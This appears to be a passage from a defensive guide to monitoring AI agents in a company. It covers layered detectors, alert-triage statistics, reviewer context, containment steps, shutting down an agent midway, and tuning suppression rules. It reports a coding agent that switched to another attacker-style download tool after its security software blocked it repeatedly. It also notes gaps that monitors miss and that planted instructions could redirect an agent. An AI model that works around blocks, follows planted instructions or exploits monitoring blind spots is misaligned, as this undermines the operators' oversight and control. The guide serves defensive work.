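Both examples are illustrations, with no measured detection rates. The service covers only agents that run on Google's platform and use its development kit. According to Google Cloud, agents that don't meet the requirements never appear in the list of monitored agents, and the service doesn't analyse a listed agent until the customer turns this on. A company could therefore mistake a list without findings for evidence that all its agents are behaving well.

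OpenAI reviews the agents that its own staff use. In March 2026, its GPT-5.4 Thinking model examined sessions after they ended, including the tool calls and the agents' internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). By October, the company had four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The invented company would have to start with something other than probes, such as counts or Markov scores, because customers who use a model through a provider usually can't read its internal activity.

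### What a second stage gains and loses

A second stage removes false alarms only if it judges the first stage's false alarms to be harmless. If both stages have to flag a session before a person sees it, the combined rates are

false positive rate = *F*₁ × *f*

recall = *R*₁ × *r*

*F*₁ is the first stage's false positive rate, and *R*₁ is its recall. The second stage also flags a share *f* of the first stage's false alarms and a share *r* of its true alerts.

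In an invented example, the first stage flags 5% of normal sessions and 90% of bad ones. The second stage, tested alone on all sessions, flags 10% of normal sessions and 80% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, *f* is 10% and *r* is 80%, so the combined recall is 72%. In the table, recall stays at 72%, one session in 10,000 is assumed to be bad, and only the overlap in false alarms changes.

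| Share of the first stage's false alarms that the second also flags | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 5 | 1.4% |
| 40% | 20 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 50 | 0.1% |

The last row is possible because the second stage alone would flag 100 normal sessions a day, which could include all 50 that the first stage flags. This could happen if both stages react to the same thing, such as the unusual number of documents the agent opens during an audit. The second stage is more likely to make different errors if it has different information, such as the user's request or the list of approved recipients. A second language model that reads the same trace with similar instructions will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

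Recall falls however much the two stages' misses overlap. In the example, it can't exceed the second stage's 80%, and it could be as low as 70% if the two stages miss entirely different sessions. Reviewers also make errors. If they recognise four in five of the bad sessions they open, the whole process finds about 58% of bad sessions. The company should therefore run staged incidents through the whole process and count how many a person confirms as bad, because testing each stage alone could hide the loss.

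The company should also compare the two stages with the first stage alone, with its threshold raised until it produces five false alarms a day. If the first stage still flags more than 72% of the bad sessions, the second stage adds only an explanation.

Layered review saves a lot of computing because the thorough judge reads only the sessions that the first layer flags. A judge that needs 48 million tokens for a full day's sessions would need only 2.4 million for the 50 flagged ones. However, the judge never reads a session that the first layer fails to flag, such as one with a forged account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. Sending every session with a payment to a changed account directly to the judge would close this particular gap.

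### Intezer's figures on AI-related alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), published by Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, covers about 16.9 million security alerts from the company's customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, concerned AI tools, but the monthly number of AI-related alerts grew nearly eightfold from February to June 2026.

| Type of AI-related alert | Share | Approximate number |
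|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk: unsafe use without an attack | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Much of the noise came from coding agents that set off rules written for human intruders. Like intruders, these agents start command shells, read stored passwords and download software. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application triggered a ransomware warning. Severity labels were little help, since 55% of all "critical" verdicts came from one rule at one customer, where it flagged a coding agent that was setting up its working environment.

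These figures don't measure how often agents go wrong. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent, and the attacks Fishbein describes are mainly phishing emails that use the names of AI companies as bait. The figures also don't give the false alarm rate of a detector with a baseline for each agent, because the alerts came mostly from older, general-purpose rules. Intezer classified the alerts itself and benefits if customers believe they need help with noise.

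The handling of the alerts is more worrying than the noise. Intezer's system classified 79.8% of the AI-related alerts as benign but closed 81.7% automatically. So at least 1.9%, or roughly 1,400 alerts, were closed without a benign verdict or a review by an analyst. The system escalated only 5.4% to a person, which is less than the share of risks and attacks combined. Even if every escalated alert was serious, a few hundred serious ones were not escalated. The system may have marked some of these for follow-up. Fishbein doesn't report how many of the unsafe cases the system closed, which a customer would need to know to evaluate it.

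### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives only a score and the words "unusual email" has to search four applications before making a decision. Review is much faster if the alert includes the relevant facts. For the session in which the administrative agent emailed out a personnel file, those facts might look like this (the details are invented).

| Information | In this session | What it tells the reviewer |
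|---|---|---|
| Joined timeline | The agent opened the file at 10:02:14 and mailed an identical file at 10:02:31 | The file left the company |
| Task given | Enter an employee's new address | Nobody asked the agent to send the file |
| Permissions | The agent may send mail, but the recipient is not on the approved list | The agent had the access but not the authority |
| Recent deployments | None in the past two weeks | A new release is an unlikely cause |

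The same timeline could be harmless with a different task and recipient. If Anna Berg, the head of personnel, had asked the agent to send the file to an approved adviser, the reviewer could close the alert within a minute.

The timeline should also include the incoming message exactly as the agent received it, with any hidden text made visible. It doesn't need to display the personnel file, because the matching fingerprints show which file was sent out. The reviewer should then search other sessions for the same sender and recipient, because one theft may be part of a series.

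The reviewer should check a language model's explanation of an alert against the records. GPT-5.4's results on ATBench suggest that a correct warning can come with a wrong explanation.

On a computer where someone uses a coding agent, the reviewer first has to work out whether the user, the agent or an intruder acted. Analysts used to treat activity the user didn't know about as a strong sign of an intruder, according to Fishbein, but now an agent may have done it with the user's credentials. Fishbein recommends running such agents in a container or a virtual machine, which limits their access and separates their activity from the user's.

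Deployment history is most useful when the same failure keeps coming back. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a tool that looks for recurring failures in an agent's sessions and investigates their causes in a saved copy of the code that was running. In a replay of 32 sessions with changes to the prompt, the agent bypassed seat selection in two sessions, down from 15, and left out dietary preferences in none, down from seven. This result shows why reviewers should look for a common cause before treating repeated alerts as separate incidents, though it doesn't show how the new prompt would do on different requests.

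### Choosing a response

The company needs responses that match both the possible harm and the strength of the evidence.

| Response | When it suits | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session | Odd behaviour with little possible harm | Almost none |
| Ask a person to confirm an action | A file is about to go to a new recipient | A delay for one task |
| Block one tool call | The call breaks a clear rule | The task fails, or the agent tries another way |
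| Pause the agent | It keeps trying after several blocks | Work waits |
| Revoke its credentials | Data is leaving, or a thief may have the key | All the agent's sessions stop |

A call can only be confirmed or blocked before it runs, so either action needs a check at the gateway or in the application. Google's anomaly detector works only after calls have run, but Google offers such a check separately in its semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026. A judge model compares a proposed call with a company's rules and can block it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

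Blocking one call doesn't necessarily stop an agent. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes an OpenAI Codex agent that tried to download Python with a Windows utility that attackers also use. Sophos's security software blocked it several times over ten minutes. The agent then switched to another such utility, and the software blocked that too. The download was harmless and came from Python's official site, but an agent following a planted instruction could search for another route in the same way. Several blocks in one session are therefore a good reason to pause the agent and ask a person.

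Pausing an agent does not stop somebody who has stolen its credentials, because the thief can use them from another computer. AWS also warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, since the agent could then restart with the same identity and permissions.

AWS recommends automatic containment above a set severity, so that an agent doesn't continue for hours while people decide. This is sensible for strong evidence, such as a personnel file on its way to an unapproved address, but not for ordinary anomaly scores. Even the best case in the table of second stages produces five false alarms a day. If each one shut the administrative agent down for an hour, about 200 of its 1,000 daily sessions would have to wait. A shutdown does much more damage than holding a single email for ten minutes, so a person should decide on it unless a clear rule has fired.

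### Stopping an agent halfway

Even a justified shutdown can leave records that contradict each other. Suppose the company revokes the agent's credentials just after the agent enters a payment in the accounting system but before it announces the payment in team chat. The payment is waiting for approval, but the finance team doesn't know it exists. An employee who finds the invoice might enter it again, and the company could pay twice.

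A database can prevent partly completed changes by grouping them into one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Separate applications rarely share transactions, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. Credentials also belong to the agent as a whole, so revoking them interrupts every session in progress. If sessions last five minutes, the administrative agent has three or four running at any moment, and most are probably unrelated to the alert.

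AWS recommends a fixed order, in which the company first saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then denies the agent's role all permissions but keeps the role itself for investigators. Finally, it alerts the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback. For the administrative agent, the fallback might be a queue of invoices for the finance team.

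Saving the copy before revoking the credentials preserves evidence and shows which tasks are unfinished, but the agent could send out another file in the meantime. The example company should therefore hold outgoing mail and payments at the gateway, save the copy, and then revoke the credentials. If it suspects that a key was stolen, it should revoke the key immediately, because the thief may not go through the gateway.

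Somebody then has to compare the list of pending operations with the audit logs and decide whether to complete or reverse each task. The agent can't do this without credentials, and its account of the work may be unreliable. To make the job easier, the company could set up the accounting system in advance to refuse a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number. It could also write down how to reverse each type of step, for example by cancelling a payment that nobody has approved yet.

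For a less urgent alert, it is better to let the agent finish its current task but give it no new ones. This avoids most half-finished records but is too dangerous if the remaining steps could do harm.

AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve a restart and testing the whole procedure every quarter. Operators can also restore access gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

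### Learning from verdicts without hiding real alerts

The verdict "false alarm" is too vague to learn much from. It could mean that someone had authorised the session, that the agent made a harmless mistake, or that the reviewer found nothing in the ten minutes available. Reviewers should record the cause and the evidence, with "unclear" as an allowed answer. A confirmed incident can then be used to write a fixed rule, as in Google's refund example, and to test the next version of the detector.

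Reviewers' verdicts are a biased sample because reviewers mostly see sessions the detector has flagged. A filter that learns from these verdicts gets little information about the incidents the detector misses. If the filter also closes alerts automatically, reviewers no longer see those alerts, and its mistakes can go uncorrected indefinitely.

A month of harmless alerts doesn't rule out a rare theft, so it isn't enough reason to switch an alert off. Suppose the alert for new mail recipients fires 20 times a day, and reviewers find all 600 alerts in a month harmless. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of such alerts could still be real, which would be one every ten days.

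Ndichu and colleagues say that overloaded analysts create blind spots through habits such as blanket suppression rules. They recommend testing a filter on data from after its training period and measuring how much it shortens the alert queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks. Only a few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in production, so there is little evidence on how many attacks automatic filters miss in practice.

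Ignoring alerts labelled low-severity is also risky. Nearly 2% of low-severity alerts from computers and other devices were genuine incidents, according to Project Awesome's *Intezer*, a summary of Intezer's 2026 report on more than 25 million alerts. At that rate, a company that ignored 1,000 of them would miss almost 20 incidents. Intezer sells a service that examines such alerts, so it has an interest in this conclusion too.

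The behaviour that triggers the most false positives can also pose the most serious risk. In Intezer's data, coding agents running with permission prompts switched off caused more false positives than any other source. Fishbein also considers them the main risk, because they act without asking the user first. A company that suppressed these alerts because developers' work is usually harmless would lose its warning about agents that could run an attacker's code.

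Sophos's engineers therefore narrowed one noisy rule but kept another. The first, more than five years old, detected a way of disguising commands, and agents had begun to format harmless commands similarly. The second blocks programs from decrypting passwords and other login data in a browser. The engineers kept it although the agent activity they examined was almost certainly benign. The distinction is sound because decrypting that data would be dangerous if somebody had hijacked the agent, so the number of harmless alerts shouldn't alone determine whether to narrow a rule.

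The invented company could keep the alert for new recipients and suppress it only when the recipient belongs to a known supplier's domain, the session began with an invoice, and the agent opened no personnel files. The exception should have an owner and an expiry date. Before the exception takes effect, the company should replay old traffic and staged incidents to find out which true alerts the exception would hide. Pogorelec reports that Google is working on a feature that would let customers test their own detectors on past traffic.

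The company should keep a record of suppressed alerts and send a few to reviewers, though this is a weak safeguard. If reviewers check one suppressed alert in 20, and a real alert is suppressed every ten days, they will find the first after about 200 days on average. Narrow exceptions matter more, because they keep most real alerts in the queue.
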